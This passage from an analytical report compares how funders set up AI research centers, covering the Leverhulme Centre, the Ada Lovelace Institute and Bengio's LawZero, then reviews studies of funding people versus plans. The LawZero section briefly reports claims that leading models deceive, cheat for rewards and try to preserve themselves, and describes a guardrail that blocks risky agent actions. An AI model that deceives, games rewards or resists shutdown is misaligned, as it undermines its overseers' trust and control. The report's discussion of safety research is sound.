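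Adams's duties include fundraising, which matters more than usual because the ten-year award should run out at about the same time as the temporary post ends. If the 2018 rule on second grants also applies to the first winners, CFI can't count on a renewal however well it has done. The university is asking donors and companies for support. The center has won other grants, including one from the Templeton World Charity Foundation for a study of how different cultures imagine AI. Several of its academics also now teach, which may give it a steadier base. Leverhulme's commitment was twice as long as Open Philanthropy's first one to CHAI, but Open Philanthropy was free to renew its support when it liked the results.

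### Ada Lovelace before it had a director

The technology trade association techUK (2018) says the idea for the Ada Lovelace Institute first came up at a digital ethics conference it held. The Nuffield Foundation then spent six months assembling eight partners, including techUK, the Royal Society, the Wellcome Trust, and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. On March 27, 2018, the foundation announced that it would give the new institute £5 million over five years. That was £1 million a year, the same as the maximum rate for a Leverhulme center.

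The foundation also announced that the institute would study how data and AI affect different groups of people, bring those people into discussions about ethics, and promote good practice. But it hadn't yet chosen anyone to run the institute. Nuffield had set up a similar body in 1991, a council on the ethics of biology and medicine.

The Nuffield Foundation first chose a temporary leader for the Ada Lovelace Institute. *Sir Alan Wilson appointed Executive Chair of the Ada Lovelace Institute* announced that Wilson, who was about to leave the top job at the Turing Institute, would have 18 months to develop the organization. The foundation advertised for a director the same day and hired a recruitment firm to help. A board, also chosen by open recruitment, would set the strategy and remit. Its first four members, including Huw Price, joined in January 2019, when Ada also published a prospectus.

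When Carly Kind started as director on July 15, 2019, the Ada Lovelace Institute already had a name, a mission, a budget, partners, a chair and a board. Kind was a human rights lawyer and a former legal director of Privacy International, which campaigns against surveillance. According to the Nuffield Foundation's *Carly Kind appointed Director of the Ada Lovelace Institute*, Kind would build the executive team, develop the research and policy priorities, and find partners for the work.

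Kind was fairly free to hire whom she wanted but shared most of a founding director's other work. Board members were supposed to suggest research questions and lead some of the work themselves, and the board was responsible for helping secure the institute's future. Ada had already gained some credibility from its partners' reputations before Kind arrived.

But Ada's mission, to make data and AI "work for people and society", rules out very little. A lawyer who has spent years on privacy will probably read it differently from an economist or a computer scientist. By hiring Kind, Nuffield made a large decision about an agenda it thought was already settled.

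### Changing directors at Ada

Kind left in February 2024 to become Australia's privacy commissioner. Francine Bennett, a board member since 2019, was already serving as interim director when the foundation announced the departure. Nuffield recruited openly again and in April named Gaia Marcus, who started in June. Bennett went back to the board. Marcus had been head of national data strategy at the government's digital department, according to London Tech Week's *Gaia Marcus*.

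The chair changed more often. Wilson retired in February 2020, and the computer scientist Wendy Hall began a three-year term that June after another open competition, according to the University of Southampton's *Wendy Hall appointed Chair of the Ada Lovelace Institute* (2020). Julie Maxton, previously executive director of the Royal Society, succeeded Hall. None of these changes seems to have altered the institute's basic purpose.

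Nuffield's first £5 million was meant to last until about 2023. The foundation evidently extended its support, since it appointed Marcus the following year and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Our funders* still lists it as a funder. Ada has also helped shape a £3.5 million program on responsible AI for a government research council. One of the program's two directors, the philosopher Shannon Vallor, has also served on Ada's board. Nuffield appointed her alongside people from Google DeepMind and the consulting firm Accenture, according to the Centre for Technomoral Futures' *Professor Shannon Vallor appointed to Oversight Board of the Ada Lovelace Institute*. The corporate appointments make Ada's description of itself as independent of the private sector a little harder to defend, and CSET's advisers raise a similar problem for CSET.

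The Nuffield Foundation's *Carly Kind will step down as Director of the Ada Lovelace Institute* credits Kind with making Ada influential in "shaping AI policy and practice". But the foundation was praising an institute it had created, and it didn't name a policy that Ada had changed. Kind's next job is better evidence of Ada's influence, because a government on the other side of the world wanted Ada's director for a senior regulatory post. Like Matheny, Kind left for government, but after more than four and a half years instead of two.

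### Was succession easier?

Having a plan first probably made it easier to replace the founding director at Ada. Nuffield hired an outsider for the job after less than five years, whereas CSET and GovAI promoted insiders and the Center for Global Development hired an outsider only after 15 years. Nuffield could advertise the job because candidates could see what the institute was for and who would pay for it. An outsider who replaced Russell at CHAI would need to bring their own research program.

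But the funding may explain the handover from Kind to Marcus as much as the mandate does. Marcus didn't have to win over donors who had backed Kind personally, because the main donor had made the appointment. CFI's succession looks more like CSET's, in that a founder's close colleague took over. It was gentler because Price stayed as chair of the strategy group. CSET shows that a center built around one person can also change leaders quickly if the funder keeps paying.

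Putting the plan first also makes a center depend more on its funder. Nuffield appoints Ada's director and board and provides its core funding, so losing the foundation's support would damage Ada far more than a director's resignation. The end of Leverhulme's funding threatens the Cambridge center more than Price's departure did.

### What the plan-first order costs

Choosing the plan before the director is slow. CFI opened 22 months after the trust announced its competition. Nuffield had hoped to have Ada fully established by the end of 2018, but Kind arrived almost 16 months after the launch. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, took at most eight months to settle Russell's grant. The competition hasn't become any quicker for applicants. For the trust's 2027 round, the University of Glasgow began its internal selection in August 2026 so that it could submit one outline the following June (*Leverhulme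 Centenary Research Centres 2027*). Anyone who proposed an AI center at the start would probably have to rewrite the plan before the trust read it.

The competition also takes a lot of people's time. At the university in the blog post, nine of the ten groups got nothing. The manager resented doing the trust's sorting for it, but was glad the prize had brought together ten new groups.

The charge that committees make safe choices is weaker here. The trust's director, Gordon Marshall, urged applicants to be adventurous, and Chris Thomas, who led York's winning bid, told Inge that the trust looks for ideas other funders might reject as too risky. CFI partly fits that description. Price, a philosopher who wanted to study machines smarter than people, was not an obvious person to give £10 million. But by 2015 Stephen Hawking was warning the public about such machines, and Price held one of the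 best-known chairs in philosophy. All four of the first winners were professors. As a postdoc in 2005, Bostrom would have had to compete with Oxford's professors for the university's only place before the trust could consider him.

The fixed remit is also a problem for anyone who wants to build something of their own. Kind had far less money than Birdsall or Matheny, and her board set the strategy. A senior official with other offers might not have applied on those terms.

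On the other hand, open recruitment can reach people the funder doesn't know, which eases the worry about grants to friends. Kind had been an independent consultant and didn't come from any of the partner organizations. The people overseeing the director were a more familiar group. Wilson came from the Turing Institute and another early board member ran the Royal Statistical Society, both of which were partners. Maxton had spoken for the Royal Society when Nuffield launched Ada.

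## Yoshua Bengio and LawZero

Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit research organization in Montreal, on June 3, 2025, to build AI systems that are safe by design. As founding director, he seems to have supplied both the idea and the research plan. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI models, and is the most cited living scientist in any field. He is still a professor at the Université de Montréal, but LawZero isn't part of the university.

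### Who brought the idea

When LawZero (2025) announced its launch, Bengio called the organization the result of a new scientific direction he had taken in 2023, after seeing how fast private companies were advancing. In *Introducing LawZero*, he also describes it as his response to evidence that leading models deceive, cheat and try to preserve themselves. Neither account credits a funder with the idea. Donors gave money before the launch, during what LawZero calls its incubation phase, so they may have affected when it opened. But neither account suggests that they decided the timing, and LawZero is probably not a funder-initiated center even in the broad sense.

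One of those donors, Open Philanthropy, had known Bengio for years. Its *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017) records a $2.4 million grant over four years for research on the risks of advanced AI, including $1.6 million for Bengio and his co-investigators. Bengio founded the institute, now called Mila, and Open Philanthropy later gave it another $2 million over two years for AI safety.

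Bengio did not take the worst risks very seriously at the time. In a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he recalled reading Stuart Russell's book in 2019 and hearing similar arguments from a student, David Krueger. He assumed the danger was far off, partly because he was making AI smarter and wanted to feel good about his work. He says ChatGPT and fear for his children's future changed his mind. A funder that looked only for the most distinguished person in AI in 2016 might have picked Bengio before he believed in the center's mission.

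The 2017 grant therefore contributed little to Bengio's change of mind. But it gave Open Philanthropy eight years of experience with his group before LawZero opened. That comes closer to Karnofsky's test of working with someone for an extended period than most founding grants do.

### The first $30 million

LawZero named five early donors but did not say how much each gave: Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The community foundation manages giving accounts for other people, so an account holder may have chosen that gift. Booth (2025), in *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Has a Plan to Make AI More Trustworthy*, put the total at nearly $30 million, and Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025) reported $30 million. The $40 million in Be Giant's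 *How to keep AI in check?* is probably the same sum in Canadian dollars.

Bengio told Axios that this funding would pay for about 18 months of basic research. That is roughly $20 million a year, nearly twice CSET's initial annual funding and 18 times the annual value of Open Philanthropy's first grant to CHAI. But CSET and CHAI each had a five-year commitment, while anyone joining LawZero in the summer of 2025 could see that it would need much more money by the end of 2026. That August, a Gates Foundation grant for work on safety and on uses of AI in science and drug discovery brought LawZero's philanthropic funding to just over $35 million.

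### An AI that predicts without wanting anything

Bengio thinks both stages of training a language model, predicting text and then reinforcement learning, can give it goals nobody chose. The model may pick up people's drive to survive by learning to imitate them, and reinforcement learning may teach it to cheat to get rewards.

His alternative is called Scientist AI. Its main part is a predictor, which takes a statement and gives the probability that it is true. LawZero would train the predictor on much the same data as an ordinary model but label the data differently. It would label most sentences only as something somebody said, and a much smaller set, such as computer-checked proofs and the results of running programs, as fact.

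The model then has to explain why people said what they said. In Bengio's example, it reads many claims that the Earth is flat. To explain them, it must estimate the probability that the Earth is flat, and it should find that everything else it has read fits better with a group of people holding a false belief. Because the model has learned the difference between the two labels, a user can later ask it what is true, not just what a person would say.

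LawZero would judge the model only by how well it explains past data, never by what happens after it gives an answer. Bengio compares it to a climate model, whose forecast isn't shaped by whether people will react to it foolishly. Earlier researchers had worried that a predictor rewarded when its predictions come true might try to make the world easier to predict, for example by killing everyone.

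The first practical use would be as a guardrail for other companies' AI agents, systems that act on their own. Suppose an agent proposes deleting old customer records, and the predictor estimates a 4% chance that the company is legally required to keep them. If the company has set its limit at 1%, the guardrail blocks the deletion. The predictor would also estimate how reliable its answer is, so that the guardrail could reject actions whose risk the predictor can't estimate reliably.

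### What donors could judge at the start

Bengio and several colleagues published a long paper on Scientist AI in late February 2025, a little over three months before the launch. Donors who were still deciding could read the argument and ask other researchers about it. Open Philanthropy had less to assess from Russell, whose center came with a list of possible topics.

But the paper offered a direction without a working system. In the 2026 interview, Bengio said that he had had "high-level intuitions" for almost two years and had done most of the mathematics in about the last eight months, so mostly after the launch. The early donors could judge whether the problem was important and the idea was sensible, but they had no proof to check or prototype to try. An unknown researcher with the same paper would probably have struggled to raise $30 million.

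Coefficient Giving now looks for a track record in the people it funds. Bengio's was only partly relevant. He had made AI more capable and built a large institute, but neither achievement shows that he can make an AI honest.

The plan has also changed. At the launch, LawZero contrasted its "non-agentic" AI with the agents that companies were building. A year later, Bengio was working on an agent too. It would use the predictor to find the action most likely to achieve a user's goal safely, and he hoped to give it the same guarantees as the predictor. He explained that the world was demanding agents, and admitted that he could have described the plan better. Donors who paid for an AI that never acts might feel misled, but those who backed Bengio's judgement have less reason to complain, since the predictor still comes first.

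### Two co-presidents

Bengio was LawZero's sole president for just over two weeks. On June 19, Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Ex-BrainBox AI boss to lead Bengio’s non-profit lab* that Sam Ramadori had become co-president and executive director. Bengio stayed on as co-president and scientific director.

Ramadori had run BrainBox AI, a Montreal company that uses AI to cut energy waste in buildings, and had worked in private equity before that. According to LawZero's *Sam Ramadori*, he had been responsible for BrainBox's fundraising and daily management. LawZero wanted him to lead its growth when it had to hire more researchers, raise more money and set up its governance.

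The arrangement is meant to let a scientist set the direction without also running a fast-growing organization. Russell has an executive director too, but Ramadori has the same title as Bengio, which should help him make decisions when Bengio is away. The Future of Humanity Institute had considered a similar split but never tried it. LawZero also avoided the problem Bostrom had with his university. Its operating partner is Mila, where Bengio was scientific director until March 2025 and remains an adviser.

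Ramadori reduces only the administrative part of the key-person risk. If Bengio left, the staff would still get paid, but LawZero describes its whole scientific direction as based on research he leads. One of the senior directors of research listed on LawZero's team page might take over the program, though none of them would have his influence with governments.

In January 2026 LawZero announced a board chaired by Maria Eitel, the founder of the Nike Foundation. Its members included the historian Yuval Noah Harari, a former head of Rolls-Royce, the chief executive of Mila, and Bengio. The members are experienced, but Bengio appears to be the only AI researcher among them, so the board may find it hard to tell him that his method isn't working.

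### From 15 researchers to C$300 million

LawZero launched with just over 15 researchers. By February 2026 it had about 30 employees and hoped to have more than 100 within a year. That summer it also took on trainees through MATS, a program for people entering AI safety research. Computing was always going to be the slow part of the plan, and LawZero expected to spend most of its money on it.

LawZero's published work so far is mainly theoretical. A white paper in February 2026 described the labeling of data and the rule against training on consequences. In July, Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) reported that LawZero had produced a formal safety case for its guardrail, meaning a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In November, Be Giant still described the honest AI as something LawZero was building.

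Most of the new money came from governments. In February, the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) listed LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation. Ottawa had also decided to back LawZero by then, although LawZero told The Logic that it couldn't yet say how much money it wanted. On September 16, the two countries announced funding that LawZero (2026) describes as up to C$300 million. That figure is a maximum, although some news reports treated the full sum as secured. If the governments pay all of it, they will have given roughly six times as much as the philanthropists.

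The governments' reasons also differ from a typical AI safety donor's. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said the investment would strengthen "Canada’s sovereign AI capacity", according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). LawZero will open an office in Berlin and build dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada with two local companies, Hypertec and 5C. LawZero needs the computers anyway, but a funder that wants national capacity may care more about where the computers are than about whether Scientist AI works.

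This money is awkward for an organization that chose to be a nonprofit partly to be "insulated from market and government pressures". In 2025, before the grant, Booth asked Bengio about OpenAI, which also began as a nonprofit and later opened a for-profit arm. He replied that he wanted to avoid profit incentives and "bring governments into the governance of LawZero". He thinks several democracies should control powerful AI together, so that no single government or company can misuse it. By that reasoning, two governments are better than one, but either could still lose interest after an election, leaving LawZero with a large staff and a lot of computers to pay for.

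### Doubts about Bengio's time

Yoshua Bengio's website lists him as a full professor, LawZero's co-president, Mila's scientific adviser and the holder of a national research chair. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of the evidence for governments, and told 80,000 Hours that he had talked to at least a dozen governments in the past year. In October 2026 he published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to researchers he had trained and others who had built on his work.

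Bengio says he spends all his working time on Scientist AI apart from his policy work, which he says elsewhere takes up a large part of it. He thinks the two help each other. Public concern could push companies to try a safer method, and having a safer method would make it easier for governments to require one. The letter could also help LawZero recruit, though he has found that even students who agree with him about the danger worry about giving up high salaries. He did make time for the mathematics, the hardest part of the work to delegate.

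### Competing with companies that spend billions

Booth compared LawZero's nearly $30 million with the roughly $200 billion, about 6,700 times as much, that large technology companies had spent the year before, mostly on AI. Bengio called even hundreds of millions of dollars "peanuts" by comparison.

LawZero would first train small models from scratch, each with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and compare each with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data. It would also retrain a larger existing model with Bengio's method and measure whether it became more honest without becoming less capable. Bengio doesn't plan to outspend the companies, but good results might persuade them, or governments, to pay the billions that a full-scale version would cost.

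This is a reasonable use of a limited budget, but it relies on busy competitors paying attention. Bengio agrees they might not. He says people at the leading companies are so focused on small improvements to their current method that they can hardly think about another one, even though they could afford to try it. The guardrail is easier to sell because a company could add it to an existing system.

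### An unproven method

Fortune (2026) reported in January that Bengio's optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the previous year, which he attributes mostly to the mathematics. He believes he can show that, under certain conditions, a Scientist AI has a vanishingly small chance of pursuing a difficult and harmful goal on its own. The guarantee wouldn't stop a person from using the system to do harm.

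The theorem also wouldn't cover the first versions. It requires training from scratch, so a retrained model loses the guarantee, and Bengio expects the early systems to fall short of the other conditions too. He thinks they will "probably" be fine. He may be right, but they would need testing like any other model, and a donor can't treat the theorem as evidence that they are safe.

It is also uncertain whether a model that learns what a fact is from mathematics and computer programs can apply the idea to politics or psychology, where almost all the data is what people say. Bengio expects the model to fail safely, by giving probabilities close to 50% when it doesn't know. But a guardrail that did this would block many harmless actions, and a company annoyed by this could raise the limit or turn the guardrail off.

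Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, raised a different objection. Many safety researchers prefer to fix the worst faults in current systems. If that cut the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%, it would be worth four times as much as a perfect method that removed the remaining 10%. Bengio replied that the world should do both, and that even a 1% chance of everyone dying is unacceptable.

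His reply is a good argument for funding an alternative to what the companies are doing, but it would support any promising alternative equally well. The case for LawZero's approach depends on his mathematics and on experiments that LawZero has only recently had the money to do at scale. Bengio also warned in the interview that people, himself included, are biased toward believing in their own work. Donors who backed him because he knows more than they do will find it difficult to correct for that bias.

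## What studies of scientists and startups say about backing people

The donors who backed Bengio, Russell and Matheny assumed that they could recognize an exceptional person and that this person, given money and freedom, would achieve more than a plan the donors had chosen themselves. There are too few AI centers to test either assumption statistically, but economists have studied much larger numbers of scientists and company founders. Some of their results are relevant to a funder choosing a director, though not all of them are encouraging.

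### Scientists funded as people

The best-known evidence for people-based funding is *Incentives and Creativity*, by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso (2011). They studied the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity that employs biomedical researchers who stay at their universities. The institute appoints researchers for five years at a time, lets them change direction and is lenient at the first review. The usual grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) pays for a project described in advance, and a scientist whose project fails may not get another grant.

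Azoulay and his co-authors compared 73 scientists whom Hughes appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who relied on NIH grants and had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. Hughes doesn't choose at random, so they used each scientist's record to estimate how likely Hughes was to pick that person, and gave more weight to the prizewinners who looked most like Hughes appointees. They then compared how each group's output changed over time, and estimated that a Hughes appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39% and the number in the most-cited 1% by 96%. The Hughes scientists also published more flops, meaning papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. A funder that practices hits-based giving would expect more flops as well as more hits.

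The weighting can only correct for differences that appear in the record. Suppose the Hughes panel hears that a candidate has an unpublished result that will open up a new line of research. Her publications look just like a prizewinner's, but her output is about to jump no matter who funds her, and the comparison would count that jump as an effect of Hughes funding. Any funder that reviews its own successes can make this mistake, and the better it is at spotting people on the rise, the more its money will appear to achieve.

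A critic at Nintil, a blog about science and technology, thinks the effect may be too large to be true, and notes that Azoulay himself isn't sure the model would work on a bigger scale. Hughes funds a narrow elite and gives them money, prestige and freedom together, so we can't tell from the study which of these helped. The comparison group was also distinguished, so the study is better evidence about how to fund excellent people than about whether to choose people over plans. It supports giving someone like David Baker, the protein designer, a long and flexible grant. It is much weaker evidence about founding directors, because the Hughes scientists already had laboratories and kept doing the same kind of job.

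European evidence suggests that the benefit may depend on a scientist's career stage. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) summarizes a 2022 study in which Reinhilde Veugelers and colleagues examined the European Research Council, which funds individual researchers through competitions. Early-career winners were more likely to do risky research afterward than applicants who had lost, but Veugelers and her colleagues found no such effect among senior winners. Perhaps established professors already work on what they like. If so, a donor shouldn't expect money to make a professor of Russell's standing bolder, and has to find one whose ideas are already unusual. The study also lends some support to Karnofsky's distrust of committees, because applicants with a record of risky work were less likely to win.

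The NIH also employs its own scientists on terms closer to people-based funding. Instead of applying for grants, they have their performance reviewed by outside boards, usually every four years. In *Comparing the outputs of intramural and extramural grants*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues examined 1,594 of these in-house awards and 97,054 grants to outside institutions, all from 2009 to 2019. Outside grants produced more papers and citations per dollar. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the projects and the scientists, in-house awards produced more research that later clinical studies cited, per dollar spent. The result held when they paired each in-house project with the most similar outside one.

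Both groups did best at what their employers valued. Universities reward publications, and the NIH wants better health. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the NIH gains from hiring scientists whose interests already match its own, though they didn't test this. If they are right, that would support Open Philanthropy's decision to look for shared goals when it backed Matheny. The findings also suggest that counting papers could make a center that is very good at briefing officials look unproductive.

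People-based funding is no longer only for an elite. NIGMS, the NIH institute that funds basic biomedical research, gives many scientists a single award to support their whole research program. By its own account, these make up more than 60% of its standard-size awards. That shows the approach is practical on a large scale, but not that it produces better science. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, was still funding research on that question in 2025. Its *Metascience Unit research grants successful applicants* (2025) includes a project called "People or Projects?", and its *Data for Metascience successful research projects* (2025) includes one that will estimate the return on fellowships. The fellowship project will track both funded and unfunded people, which would help with the selection problem in the Hughes study.

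### The jockey and the horse

Venture capitalists have long argued about whether to bet on the "jockey", meaning a company's managers, or the "horse", meaning its business. In *Should Investors Bet on the Jockey or the Horse?*, Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg (2009) tested this by following 50 venture-backed companies from an early business plan to their stock market listing, and then to an annual report about three years later. Only one of the 50 changed its basic line of business, but the managers changed much more. The chief executive from the business plan was still in the job at 72% of the companies when they listed, and at 44% of the 32 companies that had a later annual report to check.

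They repeated parts of the analysis on the non-financial startups that went public in 2004, with or without venture capital backing, and found that 7.5% had changed their line of business. They concluded that investors should put somewhat more weight on the business than on the team, because a company can replace a weak manager more easily than a weak idea.

All these companies did well enough to go public, which makes the conclusion less secure. Suppose 100 startups all keep their original business idea and 20 of them go public. Ten of those 20 keep their first chief executive, and none of the 80 failures do. A researcher who sees only the 20 will find stable businesses and many new managers, and may decide that the first manager hardly matters. But in the full group, every startup that kept its first chief executive succeeded, compared with 11% of the rest. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge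 that something like this is possible but think it unlikely, because people widely believe that startups often change their business.

The same gap in the evidence can also make founders seem to matter more than they do. If donors choose impressive people to run nearly every new center, nearly every successful center will have had an impressive founder, whether or not that helped. Nearly every failed center will have had one too, but a study of only the successes would miss that.

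The median company in the study was 23 months old when the researchers first observed it, and had 22 employees. CSET was only slightly older when Matheny left, so the study is more relevant to Open Philanthropy's choice to keep funding CSET without him in 2021 than to its original bet in 2019, when there was hardly an organization to examine. Kaplan himself made a similar exception, advising investors to bet on the business "except—perhaps—for raw start-ups", according to Chicago Booth's *Bet on the Horse*.

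Centers also differ from companies in what they own. The companies that started with more patents, stores and other assets separable from their people later replaced more of their managers. A young policy center has mostly its staff's knowledge and contacts. CSET's translations and data tools are a partial exception, and they probably made the center easier to hand over. Anyone can use CHAI's published theory of assistance games, but donors and students still come largely because of Russell.

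### What investors respond to

Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws (2017), in *Attracting Early Stage Investors*, seem to have found the opposite. They ran an experiment on AngelList, a website where startups look for investors, and sent nearly 17,000 emails about startups to 4,500 active investors. They randomly varied whether each email included information about the founding team, the company's progress, and its existing investors, then checked whether the investor clicked to learn more.

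Because the information in the emails varied at random, this experiment avoids the selection problem in the Hughes study. Two investors could receive emails about the same startup that differed only in whether they described the founders, so any difference in clicks must come from that information or from chance. The average investor responded strongly to information about the team but not to the other two kinds. The least experienced investors responded to all three.

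Investors who knew the industry, and could judge the idea for themselves, responded to the team as strongly as the others did. This suggests that investors don't value a good team only as a sign that talented people have chosen a good idea. Bernstein told Stanford Graduate School of Business that investors probably care about the team because somebody has to carry out the idea. The researchers also argue that it is rational to invest based on the team.

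The two studies appear to disagree mainly because they measured different things. Kaplan and his co-authors looked at companies that had done well enough to go public, and at which parts of those companies were still there years later. Bernstein and his co-authors looked at what initially interests investors in a company. An investor could sensibly insist on a good founder at the start and still expect to replace that founder within five years. A philanthropist would most like to know whether companies with better founders do better, and neither study shows this directly.

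Jang and Kaplan (2025), in *Venture Capital Start-up Selection*, came closer by studying failures as well as successes. They obtained the records of an early-stage venture firm that had considered more than 8,000 startups, from 2015 to 2021 according to Chicago Booth Review's *Should the ‘Jockey’ Come Before the ‘Horse’?* (2025). The firm had scored the more promising ones on team, market, product and likely exit (how investors would get their money out). The researchers then checked how the startups did, including those the firm had turned down.

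The firm had some skill at choosing startups. Those it invested in did better than those it scored and rejected, and the rejected startups did better than those it never scored. But only 32% of its investments went on to raise more than $10 million in venture funding, and only 13% raised more than $25 million. The team score was the best predictor of whether a startup would raise its first $1 million, but it did not predict larger rounds or later success. The market and product scores were better predictors of those outcomes. Jang and Kaplan think this fits with other evidence that investors give the team too much weight at the start.

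This is probably the most uncomfortable result for a funder that bets on people. Founders may still matter, because the firm may have been bad at scoring them, and some startups may have replaced weak founders later. But a funder has to rely on its own judgement of people, so either explanation should worry it.

The scores also came from people assessing for-profit companies, and a center's "market" is harder to define. It might be the number of officials who need advice on AI, or of students who want to study its risks. Both grew greatly after ChatGPT appeared, and CHAI, CSET and GovAI all benefited. A funder that credits its directors with that growth could be making the same mistake as the investors.

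### How judges of people go wrong

Investors may also look for the wrong things in a founder. Lyonnet and Stern (2025), in *Machine Learning About Venture Capital Choices*, used French government data on companies with and without venture funding to build a model that predicts which startups succeed. Investors had backed some companies predicted to do badly and passed over others predicted to do well. They favored founders who were men, had been to elite schools and lived in Paris. Such founders did succeed more often, but not by as much as the investors' choices implied.

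A funder of AI centers could easily make the same error by giving too much weight to a director's famous university or senior government job. Both are real advantages, since they help with hiring and get phone calls answered.

Backers may also favor friends and people like themselves. Fitzgerald and Ray (2025), in *How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions?*, studied the applications, scores, written comments and interview recordings of a large American startup accelerator, a program that invests in very young companies and trains their founders. According to the summary by Hacamo (2025) in *Discussion of “Group Decision Making Under Real World Uncertainty”*, judges working alone gave higher scores to founders who shared their gender, ethnicity or schooling, but this preference largely disappeared when judges decided in groups. Rules requiring consensus were also better,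 on average, at finding the stronger startups.

Many of these companies had no revenue yet, so they are closer to a new center than the companies in the jockey study. The results go against Karnofsky's view that as few people as possible should make a decision. He could fairly reply that he was looking for a few extraordinary grants, and that a rule that does better on average might still miss them. But a funder could compromise between relying on one enthusiast and giving a committee a veto. It could let one person make the final decision after several colleagues, preferably ones who don't know the candidate, have interviewed and scored the candidate separately.

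### When the leader dies

Several economists have studied leaders' deaths to measure how much a leader matters, because deaths usually have little to do with how an organization is performing. Ordinary departures are a poor measure because some leaders leave when things are going badly, and others leave when things are going so well that somebody offers them a better job.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied the coauthors of 112 eminent academic scientists who died early and unexpectedly. After a scientist's death, the coauthors' publication output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5–8% on average and did not recover.

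Collaborators lost more if their research was close to the star's, while working nearby or knowing the star well seemed to matter less. Azoulay and colleagues took this as a sign that the star had mainly been a source of ideas for a particular field. By analogy, if Russell left CHAI, people working on assistance games would lose the most, and a student who studies language models would lose less. But a star's collaborators usually had their own jobs and grants, while most of CSET's staff did not when the center was new.

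A star's death can also help other researchers. Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied the fields such scientists left behind in a later paper, described in Organizations and Markets' *Azoulay on Star Scientists* (2015). The number of papers by the star's collaborators fell sharply, while the number by everyone else rose by 8% on average. Many of the papers by non-collaborators came from newcomers to the field, and they were especially likely to become highly cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the star. A founding director with strong views can unintentionally discourage challenges in a similar way within a center, or even across a small field like AI safety. A funder that pays for nearly all the work in such a field should probably support a few people who disagree with the director it favors.

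Companies suffer much more from losing a founder. Becker and Hvide (2022) studied nearly 1,500 deaths of entrepreneurs in Norway. According to Monash University's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?*, they used official records of 73,000 firms founded between 1999 and 2015 and counted anyone who owned at least 10% of a firm at the start as an entrepreneur. Small startups often closed after a death. Larger ones tended to survive but grew less, and on average their sales were about 60% lower than they would otherwise have been. Firms more than eight years old also suffered badly.

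In an earlier version of this research, Becker and Hvide matched 341 firms whose majority owner died in the first ten years with an equal number of similar firms whose founder lived. The comparison guards against the possibility that the firms were already declining. In *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (Becker and Hvide 2015), the effects of a founder's death looked larger in industries with more educated workers and higher research spending. A research center is more like those industries than like a restaurant. Becker and Hvide also found that the harm came mostly from losing something special about the founder, not from the disruption of changing leaders.

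Two differences may explain why companies replaced their managers so easily in the jockey study but suffered so much from losing a founder in the Norwegian one. First, the jockey study left out companies that failed before they could go public. The Norwegian study included such failures, and a founder's death hurt small firms mainly by causing them to close. Second, most of the replacements in the jockey study were planned. Boards and investors could choose the successor and the timing, and often wanted a change. When a founder dies, nobody has prepared, and the founder can't answer questions afterward.

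Most departures from a center are somewhere in between. Matheny left quickly, but his successor already knew the organization, and Dafoe and Price stayed involved after stepping down. The Norwegian figure is therefore probably too high for a center whose director takes another job. It may be about right for the case Open Philanthropy feared in 2019, in which a center loses its only well-known person before it has produced much.

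### Do accomplished scholars run institutions better?

Amanda Goodall, then at Warwick Business School, has the most relevant evidence on whether a leading researcher should head a research institution. She found in *Highly cited leaders and the performance of research universities* (2009) that a university's research tended to improve some years after it appointed an accomplished scholar as president.

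Her sample was 55 research universities in the United Kingdom. She scored each university's head by how often other scholars had cited their work, adjusting for discipline because biologists collect citations faster than historians. She then compared the scores with how the universities did in the government's research assessments of 1992, 1996 and 2001, allowing for each university's income and the leader's age and field (Times Higher Education's *Scholar v-cs score best*). Good universities attract good scholars, so finding the two together at one moment would prove little. An improvement after the appointment is better evidence that the leader helped.

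This evidence still isn't conclusive. A university that has already decided to spend more on research may look for a famous scholar to lead it, and the later improvement would then come from that decision rather than from the scholar's leadership. Goodall also interviewed 26 university heads to help explain why scholars might do better. The interviews can suggest reasons, but university heads are hardly neutral on the question.

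Her result modestly supports choosing someone like Russell to lead CHAI, because CHAI produces the kind of work that research assessments reward. It applies less well to running a small center. The head of a university has deputies, lawyers and finance staff, while the director of a new institute may have to approve expenses personally. Bostrom was a highly cited scholar, but his institute's worst problems were administrative.

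Goodall's study offers almost no direct evidence about policy institutes, because no panel of professors grades the usefulness of CSET's briefings. The nearest equivalent to a scholar running a university would be a director who has excelled at policy work. By that analogy, her research supports choosing Matheny for CSET as much as it supports choosing Russell for CHAI. But this is a guess based on universities, and nobody seems to have collected similar data on think tanks.

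### How good are the funder's forecasts?

Open Philanthropy acknowledged in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts* (Muehlhauser, 2016) that its grants depend on uncertain, subjective judgements, including judgements of what grantees can do. Its staff write down predictions when they recommend a grant, such as a 70% chance that an organization will hire five researchers within two years. By March 2022 they had made 2,850 predictions, of which 1,345 were ready to check, and Open Philanthropy had scored 743.

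In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) found that staff were fairly well calibrated: things they called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. The main exception was predictions of 90% or more, which came true less often than predicted.

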